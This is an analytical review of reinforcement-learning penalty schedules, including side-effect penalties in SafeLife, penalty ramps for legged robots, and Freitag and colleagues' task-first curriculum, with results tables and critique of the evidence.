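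PPO also trained on the easier levels first, so those levels alone can't explain why the AUP agent did better. They do make this task a poor test of the ramp, because an agent that can already build when it meets the spawners can probably tolerate a larger λ, and a constant coefficient might have worked there too.

### Raising the final coefficient

Turner also trained agents on the easy creation task with final coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The last column shows side effects divided by reward.

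| λ* | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | – |

At λ* = 0.1, the agent did nearly all the work of the unpenalised agent with about half the damage. At higher values, it did less damage only because it worked less. At 0.5, it earned well under half as much reward and did slightly more damage per unit of reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. These are averages over several runs, so the middle rows could reflect agents that all worked a little or a mixture of working and idle agents.

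Every ramp in the table had the same length, so a higher final coefficient also meant a faster increase. The table is therefore only partial evidence that too large a coefficient causes inaction. The coefficient took 3.9 million steps to reach 0.1 with λ* = 0.1, about 774,000 with λ* = 0.5, about 386,000 with λ* = 1, and about 77,000 with λ* = 5. The motionless agent at λ* = 5 may have found the best policy for that penalty, or it may have stayed still because the penalty rose before it could build anything. Extending the ramp while keeping λ* fixed would help separate these explanations.

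It is also unclear where the ramps in the sweep began, because Turner gives a starting value of 0.01 and then, in the same description, 0.001. The difference is probably unimportant for most of the ramp. With λ* = 0.1, the midpoint is 0.055 if the ramp starts at 0.01 and 0.0505 if it starts at 0.001. It could matter in the first few hundred thousand steps, when the higher starting value would give an untrained agent a penalty up to ten times as large. In the earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues also give two defaults for the final value λ*, 0.01 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix.

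In that version's sweep, the default agent had almost no side effects, although its learning curve in the main experiment was clearly above zero. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission noticed this discrepancy and was also surprised that raising λ from the default increased side effects. The sweep had used only the last episode of each run, while the learning curves showed a rolling average. In the later sweep, which averages 100 episodes, side effects fall steadily as λ* rises.

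The later figures differ. The default agent has 27.8% of PPO's side effects in the main comparison and 52% in the sweep, on the same type of level and apparently with the same settings. The two experiments used different numbers of level sets and may have started λ at different values. It seems safest to say that the penalty removed roughly half to three quarters of the side effects on the easy creation task.

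Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested choosing λ* by going in the opposite direction. A designer can apparently start with a large coefficient and lower it until the agent does its job, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. The designer tries each coefficient on a separate agent, so λ can still rise within each training run.

### Did the ramp help?

Turner and his colleagues report no run with the same auxiliary reward and λ fixed at 0.1 from the start, so their results show that a ramped AUP penalty can work, but not that the ramp was necessary.

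Their other experiments are similar to such a run but can't replace it. The published settings list a single coefficient, 0.001, for a variant whose auxiliary reward is a random weighting of the screen instead of the encoder's output. If this means a constant λ, it is a hundred times smaller than the main agent's final coefficient. The agents with the starting-state penalty may also have had a constant coefficient, since Turner mentions no schedule for them. They learned the easy creation task with few side effects, although they earned less reward than the AUP agent. So a penalty applied from the first step need not stop an agent from learning, at least on easy levels and with that measure of side effects.

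The 2019 gridworld experiments also seem to have used a constant coefficient. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default and described no ramp, yet their agents generally earned the task reward and avoided side effects, probably because of how they learned. Each agent acted at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes and took some random actions after that. It used Q-learning, which can learn the value of a careful route from random behaviour. A heavy penalty could not stop it from exploring, so it was much less likely to get stuck in inaction. PPO can get stuck more easily because it explores with its current policy.

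When training the SafeLife policies, Turner and colleagues gave PPO an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1, ten times the weight they used when training the value network. This should have kept the agents trying different actions while λ rose. It may also have made the ramp less necessary, but they didn't test this by varying the bonus and the schedule together.

Turner also suggests that the penalty itself might have produced the good results by acting as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards behaviour useful for the task. Designers normally need to know the task to write a shaping reward, so it would be surprising if a penalty based on an arbitrary auxiliary reward had this effect.

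His evidence is the speed of learning on the easy creation task. PPO took 2 million steps to converge. The AUP policy started training at step 1.1 million and matched PPO by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps of its own. Over that period λ averaged about 0.019 and ended near 0.037. If the penalty had hindered early learning, we would expect the AUP agent to be slower than PPO.

If the shaping hypothesis is right and the penalty guides the agent, starting with a λ of 0.1 might speed up learning, and the ramp would only delay the benefit. If the penalty instead gets in the way, as the argument for the ramp assumes, the same λ should slow the agent down or make it idle. A small penalty could also guide the agent while a large one stops it. Training agents at several constant coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1 would show where the effect changes.

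The evidence for shaping is rather thin. Turner and his colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy creation task, which may partly explain the fast learning there. On the levels with more green cells, the AUP agent earned less than PPO. Turner and his colleagues saw shorter episodes in their early runs and proposed, as one mechanism, that small penalties for movement discourage wandering. In the later runs on the levels with more green cells, however, the AUP agent's episodes were longer than PPO's.

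Another experiment suggests that the choice of auxiliary reward matters more than the presence of a penalty. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers used the task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent earned about as much as unpenalised PPO and did about as much damage. They explained that changes in the agent's ability to earn the task reward did not correlate with damage to the green cells. If λ followed the usual ramp in that run, the ramp alone was not enough to prevent the damage.

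### Training for longer

Another reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission asked what would happen after 5 million steps, and whether the agent might eventually learn to satisfy the single auxiliary reward while causing more side effects. The researchers then continued three runs per task to 15 million steps. The side-effect score changed as follows:

| Task | Change between 5 and 15 million steps |
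|---|---|
| Easy creation | −24% |
| Creation with more green cells | −53% |
| Creation with spawners | +17% |
| Removal | −12% |

On the three types of level without spawners, some of the damage at 5 million steps was therefore due to unfinished learning. The clearest case is creation with more green cells, where the score more than halved. It would not have fallen like this if the agent could no longer unlearn the habit. This also suggests that stopping training when λ reaches its final value can make AUP look less effective than it is.

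The increase on the levels with spawners is harder to interpret. It might be noise, since there were only three runs and results varied widely between sets of levels. It might also be the problem the reviewer had in mind, in which the agent learns to earn more reward in ways that damage green cells but have little effect on the auxiliary reward. More time under the penalty would not fix that, because the penalty would not reflect the damage.

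The researchers didn't specify what λ did during the extra 10 million steps. If it stayed at 0.1, the agents had more time to adapt to a constant penalty. If the researchers instead stretched the ramp over all 15 million steps, the penalty also increased more slowly, and either the longer training or the slower ramp could explain the improvement. They also didn't train an agent at λ = 0.1 from the beginning, so we can't tell whether the early period of weak penalties increased the remaining side effects.

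Turner later added a note to his and his colleagues' summary, saying that he now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. In his view, rewards in many cases work more like a learning rate for each piece of experience, strengthening some behaviour more than other behaviour. If so, the whole sequence of coefficients describes the training better than the final one does. The early period then matters, because an agent on this ramp did half of its learning with λ at or below 0.05.

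## Time-based and competence-based ramps in robot control

Robotics researchers use similar ramps for penalties on wasted energy, jerky motion, hard contact or leaving a permitted range. These penalties do not cover changes to the surroundings, so a robot that scores well can still knock over a vase. Like side-effect penalties, they give the robot an incentive to give up on the task, because standing still avoids most of them.

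Bad habits are probably easier to correct in robots, though. A penalty on energy depends on the robot's own movements and arrives at every time step, so the learner can easily connect the penalty with its actions. A wasteful gait can also improve through many small changes that each save a little energy, whereas a SafeLife agent that has learned to build on top of a green pattern may have to find a different site.

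### Ramps that follow the training clock

Solo12 is a small four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train it in simulation to move at a commanded velocity. They subtracted penalties from the reward for power loss, slipping feet, low steps, a tilting or bouncing body, unusual joint angles and abrupt changes in the joint targets. They found that with so many penalties, the agent may learn to ignore the command and stand still.

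Standing still also earns some of the task reward. The tracking reward is proportional to exp(−e²), where e is the difference between commanded and actual velocity. A motionless robot therefore earns 78% of the maximum when the command is to walk forward at 0.5 m/s, and 37% at 1 m/s. It earns about 32% on average over the full range of forward, sideways and turning commands used in training.

Aractingi and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a factor k that rises linearly from 0 to 1:

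r = r_vel − k · r_pen.

A second factor, which rose more slowly than k, scaled the simulated noise and the commanded velocities. The penalties therefore approached full strength while the robot was still practising slower commands, for which standing still earns more of the tracking reward than it does for faster ones. With commands at half their full range, a motionless robot earns about 72% of the maximum tracking reward.

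The ramp was tested against training without a curriculum, using three random seeds for each setup. The published results are learning curves, with no final numbers. The robots trained without a curriculum learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with less reward. They incurred low penalties but followed commands badly, which fits the explanation that early penalties discourage robots from doing the task.

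The runs without a curriculum provide the control that the SafeLife studies lacked, but they may have differed from the main runs in two ways. The main runs introduced rough ground only in the last 1,000 of about 10,000 training iterations, and it is unclear whether the runs without a curriculum also delayed it. A third set of runs kept the penalty ramp but used rough ground from the start, and those robots followed commands badly too. The ramp was therefore not enough by itself, and we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

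Aractingi and colleagues also trained a set of robots on the tracking reward alone. These robots followed commands very well, but their total reward was very low once penalties were included. The ramped robots started training on the same reward and ended with low penalties, so they apparently adapted their gait as k rose. This is evidence against strong habit persistence, although k began rising early and the robots had no long penalty-free phase to practise a wasteful gait.

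Aractingi and colleagues also varied the final weight of the power penalty and tested each robot at a commanded forward speed of 1.5 m/s.

| Final power weight | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

Unlike the SafeLife agents, which mostly stopped working as λ* increased, these robots gradually gave up accuracy to save power. Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails at weights above 10, but even the robot trained at a weight of 20 was still moving, since standing still would give an error of at least 1.5 m/s.

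Their ramp followed an earlier one for ANYmal, a dog-sized robot weighing about 32 kg. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, explain that low penalties on joint torque and speed produce unnatural motion, while high ones produce standing, because standing is already a good local optimum. The ANYmal policy outputs target joint positions, so even before training it acts as a standing controller, close to that optimum. This reduces early falls but may also make it easy for the policy to keep standing.

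They multiplied every cost term that was unrelated to the task by a factor k, which they updated at each training iteration:

k ← k^0.997, starting from k = 0.3.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k approaches 1 without reaching it. After j iterations, k equals 0.3^(0.997^j).

| Iteration | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.61 |
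| 500 | 0.76 |
| 811 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 1,500 | 0.99 |

The factor k rises by about 0.0011 per iteration at first but by only 0.00017 at iteration 1,000. In a long run, the robot therefore trains for many iterations under almost the full penalty, whereas Turner's linear ramp reached its final value only as training ended. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing the exponent so that k is about 0.9 or almost 1 by the end of training. They also suggest watching the first hundred iterations and setting the starting value so that the robot doesn't tend to stand still. ANYmal had no warm start in the sense used here, because almost a third of the penalty applied from the first iteration.

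While following random commands, the trained robot used 78.1 W on average, compared with 97.3 W under the best existing controller, and it followed the commands more accurately. Weak early penalties evidently didn't prevent an efficient gait. However, the older controller was designed by hand, and Hwangbo and colleagues report no run with constant penalties in their main text. They suspect that many other gradually rising schedules would work about as well.

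### When a steep penalty is hard to learn

Another reason to start with a small coefficient, besides avoiding inaction, is to limit errors in the neural network that estimates returns. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020) raised this concern in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action so that the agent can usually choose the one with the highest estimate. A large penalty for crossing a boundary makes the true return drop sharply there. The network fits this drop poorly, and its errors can extend into the permitted region, so it may misjudge actions that violate no constraint.

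Yoo and colleagues first demonstrated the problem without an agent by training a network to fit a one-dimensional curve with a penalty outside the range from −5 to 5. With a constant penalty slope of 50, the network's estimates were also wrong inside the permitted range. When they instead doubled the slope repeatedly from 0.1 to 50, the fitting error rose during the increases but ended lower than with either of the constant penalties they tried.

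They then trained agents to control a simulated vehicle that had to stay within limits on position and speed. The penalty was μ times the size of the violation, and μ increased as follows:

1. Start at μ = 0.05.
2. Double μ when the network's training loss falls below 30% of its maximum since the last increase.
3. Stop at μ = 20, which takes nine increases.

The schedule therefore raises the penalty only after the network has fit the current one. This resembles the classical penalty methods described earlier. The number of episodes between increases depends on the loss, so the ramp isn't strictly time-based. It isn't competence-based either, because it doesn't use a measure of how well the agent drives.

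Yoo and colleagues compared this schedule with two constant penalties, using 100 random seeds for each. One subtracted 20 for any violation, and the other subtracted 20 times the size of the violation. In the table, a good policy stays within the limits and has a sufficiently low running cost.

| Penalty | Agents within the limits | Agents with a good policy | Average violation of the other agents |
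|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for any violation | 82 | 42 | 0.948 |
| Constant, proportional to violation | 62 | 48 | 2.051 |
| Gradually increased, proportional to violation | 93 | 83 | 0.137 |

The last two rows test scheduling directly because they differ only in the path to the same final reward. Gradually raising μ increased the number of good policies from 48 to 83 and made the remaining violations much smaller. Each group had found ten good policies by episode 1,000, so the whole difference appeared in the second half of training.

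Avoiding inaction is unlikely to explain this result, because a moving vehicle that never brakes soon crosses the position limit. The benefit more likely came from better value estimates, as Yoo and colleagues argue. However, their task was very simple. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, because 22 of the 48 good policies under the constant proportional penalty appeared in the last 500 episodes. It is also unclear how far the result applies to actor-critic methods such as PPO.

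### Ramps that follow competence

The time a robot needs to learn a task is hard to predict, which is one reason to use a competence-based schedule instead of a time-based one. Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues (2022) applied a competence-based schedule to an automotive assembly task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control in High-Dexterity Assembly Tasks*. They wanted the robot to respond to contact forces, and they trained it entirely in simulation before transferring it to an industrial setup.

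According to Freitag and colleagues, agents trained directly on the full reward were very sensitive to the individual weights and ended in local optima, so Leyendecker and colleagues gradually increased the constraint weights based on task success. This seems well suited to assembly, because a robot can't join parts without touching them, and a heavy penalty on force before the first success would give it a reason to avoid contact.

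Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, used a weight that changes continuously with the task reward. They divided the reward for a simulated robot arm into a task reward R and a "common-sense" reward F, which describes how the arm should behave whatever its task, such as moving at a certain speed. They learned F from expert demonstrations while they trained the arm. F was therefore random at first, and they found that using it at full weight led to worse task performance, though they describe this finding without figures. Their solution was to train on

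r = R + (R/R_max) · F,

where R_max is the largest possible task reward in a single step.

Glazer and colleagues call this curriculum learning, but R is the reward at the current step, not the agent's return or success rate. The weight therefore depends on the arm's situation, and a trained agent gets the same weight as an untrained one in the same situation. The average weight rises during training only because a better agent spends more time in situations with a high task reward.

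If F is a penalty −C, the formula becomes R · (1 − C/R_max). As long as C is smaller than R_max, a step that earns task reward never has a negative total, so the penalty can't make inaction better than working. But the penalty has no effect when R is zero. This would be a serious flaw for side effects, because a household robot could break a vase on the way to its job without losing any reward. Longer training wouldn't fix this, since the penalty's weight would still be zero at that moment.

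Later experiments suggest that Glazer and colleagues needed the variable weight mainly because F was unfinished. When they trained new agents from scratch with the learned F at full weight, every agent in the single-task experiments reached a 100% success rate. However, they had chosen tasks that the algorithm already learned well, and the new agents didn't acquire the intended style of movement, so the learned reward may have had little influence on the agents.

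Both of these schedules give more weight to the secondary terms when the robot does well. The one in *OmniH2O* (2024), which describes a system for making humanoid robots copy human movements, also lowers the penalties explicitly when the robot does badly. It multiplies every negative reward term by a scaling factor s and leaves the positive terms unchanged. The factor depends on the average episode length:

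- Below 40, s ← 0.9999 · s.
- Above 120, s ← 1.0001 · s.
- Between 40 and 120, s stays the same.

Episode length presumably measures competence because a failure ends the episode early. Doubling s takes about 6,900 consecutive increases, so a few unusually long episodes make little difference. The gap between the thresholds also stops s from switching direction whenever performance changes slightly.

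The scaled terms include the penalty for ending an episode early, which has a weight of −250. When the robot fails often, the rule also reduces this penalty, so the positive rewards for copying the movement have to provide more of the incentive to continue.

The formula has no upper limit. Unless the software imposes one, the penalties keep growing as long as episodes average more than 120, and there is no final coefficient λ* in the sense used here. A longer training run could therefore end with a stricter reward. However, the rule can lower the penalties if they become heavy enough to make the robot fail. *OmniH2O*'s description of the rule includes no comparison with constant penalties.

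### Agents that never reach the threshold

Under a competence-based schedule, an agent that never reaches the pass mark never receives the penalty, however much damage its failed attempts cause. Freitag and colleagues saw a penalty fail to start this way with a simulated swimming fish while testing thresholds that automatically start a second training phase, in which a penalty on acceleration applies. One threshold required an average task reward of half the maximum, and another required the policy's training loss to stay below a set value. The fish met neither condition, so the penalty never took effect under either rule. These two rules had the highest average task rewards in the comparison because they left out the penalty on this task, so comparing the rules by task reward alone would have favored them despite this failure.

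The coefficient can also stop rising before it reaches λ*. If a schedule had increased Solo12's power weight only while the velocity error was at most 0.10 m/s, the table above suggests that the weight would have stopped between 1 and 2, even with λ* set to 10. With a limit of 0.15 m/s, it would have stopped between 4 and 10. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from separately trained robots, but they show that the error limit can determine the final coefficient more than λ* does.

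The opposite failure occurs when a robot can pass the test without doing its task. A humanoid that stands still without falling might have very long episodes. A rule based on episode length would then keep raising the penalties, which would favor standing still even more, unless the software ends an episode when the robot stops following the target movement. Measuring task success directly avoids this problem.

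A designer could combine a competence test with a deadline, after which the penalty coefficient rises even if the agent hasn't passed the test. Some slow learners would probably then stop attempting the task. That may be acceptable for side effects, since an agent that fails at its task and damages its surroundings is worse than one that does nothing.

### Penalty ramps as a standard tool

Penalty ramps are now common enough that robotics software includes them. mjlab, a software library for training robots in simulation, has a built-in function called reward_weight that raises or lowers the weight of a reward term when training reaches chosen numbers of steps. Its documentation page *Curriculum* recommends the function for introducing penalties gradually after the policy has learned basic locomotion. The function only counts steps, so the user has to estimate when the policy will have learned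 this.

The same library already uses competence to adjust the terrain. A robot moves to harder ground if it walks far enough in an episode and to easier ground if it doesn't. Users can make penalties respond to performance by writing their own function, which can read any performance measure and change the penalty weights.

These tools make ramps easy to add, but the ramps don't always help. According to Freitag and colleagues, Pathare and colleagues (2025) trained autonomous trucks with a reward that gained new terms in three stages and found the staged approach largely ineffective.

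Like Freitag and colleagues, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns about abrupt reward changes, adding that they can leave the policy optimised for an intermediate objective. It recommends evaluating the policy on the final task metric throughout training. With a penalty ramp, this means calculating the return at λ* while the agent trains with a smaller λ. In the fish task, this evaluation would have included the acceleration penalty that the training reward left out.

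## Two-stage training with the task first

The most systematic test of a warm start comes from Chalmers University of Technology. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on the task alone, then added penalties for how they moved. In March 2026, Freitag and colleagues extended the work to more environments and examined the timing more closely. Both versions use the same algorithm, trained on the full reward from the first step, as a control.

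### The algorithm

The reward is the mixture introduced earlier,

r_w = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux,

of a task reward r_base and an auxiliary reward r_aux for the manner of movement. Training runs as follows:

1. Set w = 0 and train on the task. Store the task reward and the auxiliary reward of every action separately.
2. Keep checking whether the agent has learned the task.
3. Once it has, raise w from 0 to its target over a fixed number of steps (200,000 in the main experiments) and hold it there.
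4. For every update, draw a batch of stored experience and compute its reward with the current w.

A stored action with a task reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of −0.6 has a combined reward of 0.8 at w = 0, 0.45 at w = 0.25 and 0.1 at w = 0.5.

Freitag and colleagues built the method on soft actor-critic and TD3. Both keep exploring after the penalty is introduced, soft actor-critic through its bonus for randomness and TD3 through random noise in its actions. The method also keeps the trained networks at the switch, and resetting them temporarily destabilised training. The switch is never reversed, so w keeps rising even if the agent abandons the task.

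### Three rules for the switch

The *actor fit* rule starts the second phase when the actor's training loss has stayed below −50 for 20,000 steps. This loss is the negative of the critic's estimate of the return, so the estimate must stay above 50 for that long. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.5 per step gives a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The maximum reward per step in these tasks is 1, so the threshold corresponds to roughly half the best possible performance.

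The *reward threshold* rule requires an average task reward of at least 0.5 over the last 1,000 steps. It uses measured reward instead of the critic's forecast, but on these tasks the two rules test nearly the same thing. That is probably why the simulated fish, whose penalty never started, failed both.

Neither number suits every task or algorithm. In the 2024 experiments TD3 used a discount factor of 0.999, at which a return of 50 needs a reward of only 0.05 per step. In the workshop version, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues' *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2025), TD3 switched after about 270,000 steps on the fish-swimming task, while soft actor-critic, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the same threshold, did not switch in any run. For a mobile robot the researchers had to choose new thresholds, −10 for TD3 and −20 for soft actor-critic.

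The *reward plateau* rule avoids this by checking whether the agent is still improving. It smooths the curve of average task reward, fits a straight line to the most recent 75 points, and starts the second phase when the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten checks in a row. The fit gives less weight to outliers, so a few lucky episodes don't distort the slope. The curve is flat before learning begins, so the rule also requires the agent to earn more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps.

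Freitag and colleagues adopted the plateau rule because its settings don't depend on the algorithm or on how much reward a task offers. They used the same settings in all their main experiments. An agent that levels off at mediocre performance still receives the penalty, which is what a designer worried about side effects would want.

The rule still depends on the scale and sign of the reward. A slope of 0.001 is a smaller relative change if the task gives a reward of 100 per step instead of 1. The comparison with a random policy also fails if rewards are negative. If a random policy scores −10, the threshold is −15, which an agent that has learned nothing already exceeds.

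### What the warm start achieved

The 2026 experiments covered three groups of simulated environments:

- Twelve tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection that includes a walking figure, a swimming fish and a finger that spins an object. The auxiliary reward penalised large actions.
- Four came from ManiSkill3, where a robot arm picks up a cube, pulls one, pulls one with a tool, or stands a peg upright. The auxiliary reward penalised jerk, effort and abrupt changes of command.
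- In the last, a mobile robot drove to a goal past obstacles. The auxiliary reward covered speed, smoothness and distance from a planned path.

The table gives averages over both algorithms and three random seeds, taken from the last 50,000 training steps.

| Environments | Target w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
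| Control Suite | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |

Task performance improved much more than the full reward did. On the Control Suite, the published penalty formula would cap the full reward at 0.5, but many agents score above 0.9, so the scores must use a rescaled penalty. If the rescaled term runs from 0 for the largest actions to 1 for no movement, its average fell from about 0.86 to 0.79 with the warm start. This drop held back the full reward, as the agents moved more vigorously to do more of the task.

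On this scale, a motionless agent that earns nothing from the task scores 0.5. Three tasks stand out:

| Task | TD3, full reward from the start | TD3, task first | Soft actor-critic, full reward from the start | Soft actor-critic, task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Walker run | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Cheetah run | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The agents trained on the full reward from the start scored about as much as they would have by standing still. These three tasks account for about nine tenths of the net gain in full reward across the twelve tasks, and finger spin alone accounts for more than half. On ManiSkill3, the whole net gain came from pulling a cube with a tool, because the changes on the other three tasks cancelled out. The warm start seems to have helped agents that would otherwise have stayed inactive, with little effect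 where the agent would have learned the task anyway.

An agent that is moderately good at everything could also get a total of 0.46. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends tracking task success and each reward component separately, which would show the difference.

Freitag and colleagues also found in 2024 that the task is easier to learn first on its own. They trained the mobile robot for 300,000 steps on the task reward, either alone or with auxiliary terms, and every addition lowered the success rate. Even a collision penalty mainly hindered exploration, so they left it out.

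### Heavier penalties

On ManiSkill3, Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with target weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agents trained on the full reward from the start already did much worse at 0.25. The warm-started agents maintained their performance at 0.25 and did worse at 0.5, though still better than the others. At 0.75, every method ended near 0% success.

The warm-started agents at 0.75 had the same first phase as those at 0.25, because the target weight has no effect until the switch. They had therefore almost certainly learned the tasks and then stopped doing them. At w = 0.75 the penalty coefficient λ is 3, so doing a task scores higher than staying still only if the extra penalty is less than a third of the extra task reward. Perhaps no policy on these tasks keeps the penalty that low, or perhaps one does and the agents failed to find it. A quick check would be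 to take the successful agents trained at 0.25, score them with a weight of 0.75, and compare them with a motionless arm.

The mobile robot is a clearer case of a reward that no schedule can fix. Freitag and colleagues did not weight the robot's reward of 10 for reaching the goal, so it stayed at 10 as w rose. When they did weight it, it shrank to 5 at w = 0.5, and soft actor-critic did better by ignoring the goal. Smooth driving at the right speed earns about 0.5 per step at that weight, so ten more steps of driving were worth as much as reaching the goal, before discounting. Freitag and colleagues considered this version of the reward ill-defined.

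### A jump or a ramp

The researchers tested the timing of the switch using soft actor-critic on four Control Suite tasks and the tool-pulling task, with a target of w = 0.5. They compared the three rules with fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 of the 2,000,000 training steps. Only the switch at 250,000 was clearly too early, possibly because soft actor-critic needed nearly 500,000 steps on average to pass the actor fit test on the walker's running task, according to the 2025 switching times. Even that switch beat training on the full reward from the start.

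They then varied the transition with both algorithms. The weight either jumped straight to 0.5 or rose to it over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps. The rise was either linear or followed a cosine curve, which is slower at both ends than in the middle. Longer transitions did slightly better, but the results were close. In the 2025 version, Freitag and colleagues had found no substantial difference on the mobile robot between a jump and linear transitions of 50,000 and 100,000 steps. They suggest that the jump does little harm because the full reward includes the task reward, so the two phases push the policy in similar directions.

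These results suggest tuning the length of the warm start before the shape of the ramp. A ramp of 200,000 steps is still a reasonable precaution, because it takes only a tenth of the training.

The researchers did not compare transitions at w = 0.75 on ManiSkill3, where the agents gave up and a ramp should help most. In the worked example, a jump was dangerous when it raised λ past the point at which the agent's current way of doing the task stopped being worthwhile. If w = 0.5 is below that point for the newly trained agents, a jump and a ramp should lead to much the same result.

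The 2024 experiments contain a case in which a jump apparently did go wrong. In the cartpole swing-up task, the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. The penalty switched on at full strength, with these average scores for warm-started soft actor-critic:

| Penalty weight in training | Average switching step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97,000 | 725 ± 2 |
| 1.0 | 84,000 | −79 ± 2 |

Freitag and colleagues scored all agents at a penalty weight of 1.0. The agents trained at 0.5 scored far higher than the agents trained at 1.0, which scored about the same as an agent that barely moves. (The 2025 version prints the same scores but gives the scoring weight as 0.5. If that is correct, the agents trained at 0.5 would still score at least 450 at a weight of 1.0, because the task reward cannot exceed 1,000.) A good policy for a weight of 1.0 therefore existed, but all four runs trained at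 that weight failed to find it after passing the test for having learned the task.

An obvious remedy would be to pause at 0.5 before going to 1.0. The 2026 experiments did not include this task, so we don't know whether a ramp would have helped these agents.

All of this applies to off-policy learners. PPO keeps no replay buffer and may be more sensitive to a jump.

### Caution or old habits

We can also use the 2024 scores to check directly whether habits persist. Freitag and colleagues trained TD3 on the task alone, on the full reward from the start, and on the task first before switching abruptly to the full reward. They scored all the agents with the full penalty, which subtracts the average size of the agent's actions at each of 1,000 steps. The scores below are averages and standard deviations over four seeds for seven of the fifteen tasks.

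| Task | Task reward only | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 191 ± 34 | −80 ± 1 | 561 ± 74 |
| Walker run | −301 ± 72 | −61 ± 5 | 202 ± 126 |
| Walker walk | 226 ± 82 | 391 ± 447 | 613 ± 98 |
| Walker stand | 300 ± 83 | 783 ± 128 | 799 ± 105 |
| Fish upright | 60 ± 95 | 626 ± 176 | 634 ± 174 |
| Cartpole balance | 704 ± 186 | 798 ± 226 | 847 ± 73 |
| Ball in cup | 110 ± 612 | 867 ± 34 | 439 ± 760 |

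In walker stand and fish upright, the most informative rows, agents trained on the task alone moved wastefully and scored badly. Agents that started this way but had the penalty added later scored as well as agents that had it from the start, so there is no sign that wasteful movement became a lasting habit. In finger spin, adding the penalty later also worked much better than training on the task alone, while applying it from the start prevented the agent from learning the task at all.

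On most of the other eight tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, which can be large. Freitag and colleagues ran a second set of finger-spin agents with the penalty weight at zero in both phases. This should have made no difference, but the second set averaged 14 instead of 191.

The 2026 timing test supports the same conclusion. Agents that practised without a penalty for 1,000,000 steps ended up doing about as well as agents that did so for 500,000. If wasteful movement became harder to unlearn with practice, the agents that practised longer should have done worse.

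Some of the 2026 results look more like residual habit. On picking up and pulling a cube, the warm-started agents earned slightly less of the full reward than the others, by 0.01 to 0.05. Freitag and colleagues report that the warm-started agents' task reward and success were at least as good, so the shortfall must come from rougher or more effortful movement. That movement may be left over from the first phase, or it may result from doing the task faster. The researchers did not train the agents for longer to see whether the shortfall would disappear.

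This penalty, like the others, is on the robot's own movements. Bad habits there are probably easier to correct than habits that cause side effects, so these results may not carry over to side-effect penalties.

### Where the warm start did worse

In the 2026 results, the warm start lowered the average full reward in 10 of 34 comparisons, raised it in 21 and left it unchanged in three. Most of the losses were small. The largest was for TD3 on the swimming fish, where the average fell from 0.51 to 0.38, but the warm-started runs had a standard deviation of 0.22. Freitag and colleagues say that losses occurred mostly where agents learned little of the task and those without the warm start did well by exploiting the auxiliary reward.

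The losses in the earlier experiments were larger. The table compares soft actor-critic with and without a warm start at a penalty weight of 1.0, on the four tasks where the warm start lowered its score by more than 100 points.

| Task | Full reward from the start | Task first | When the penalty began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn, easy | 293 ± 488 | 11 ± 576 | After 1.6 million of 2 million steps |
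| Finger turn, hard | −39 ± 419 | −288 ± 468 | Never |
| Fish swim | −65 ± 119 | −262 ± 296 | Never |
| Pendulum swing-up | −8 ± 254 | −131 ± 467 | After about 500,000 steps |

Three of these losses probably have little to do with learned habits, because the penalty came very late or not at all, so the agents kept taking large actions. The same problem may explain the ball-in-cup result for TD3. One of its four runs never switched, and three runs near 880 and one near −880 would give its average of 439 and standard deviation of 760.

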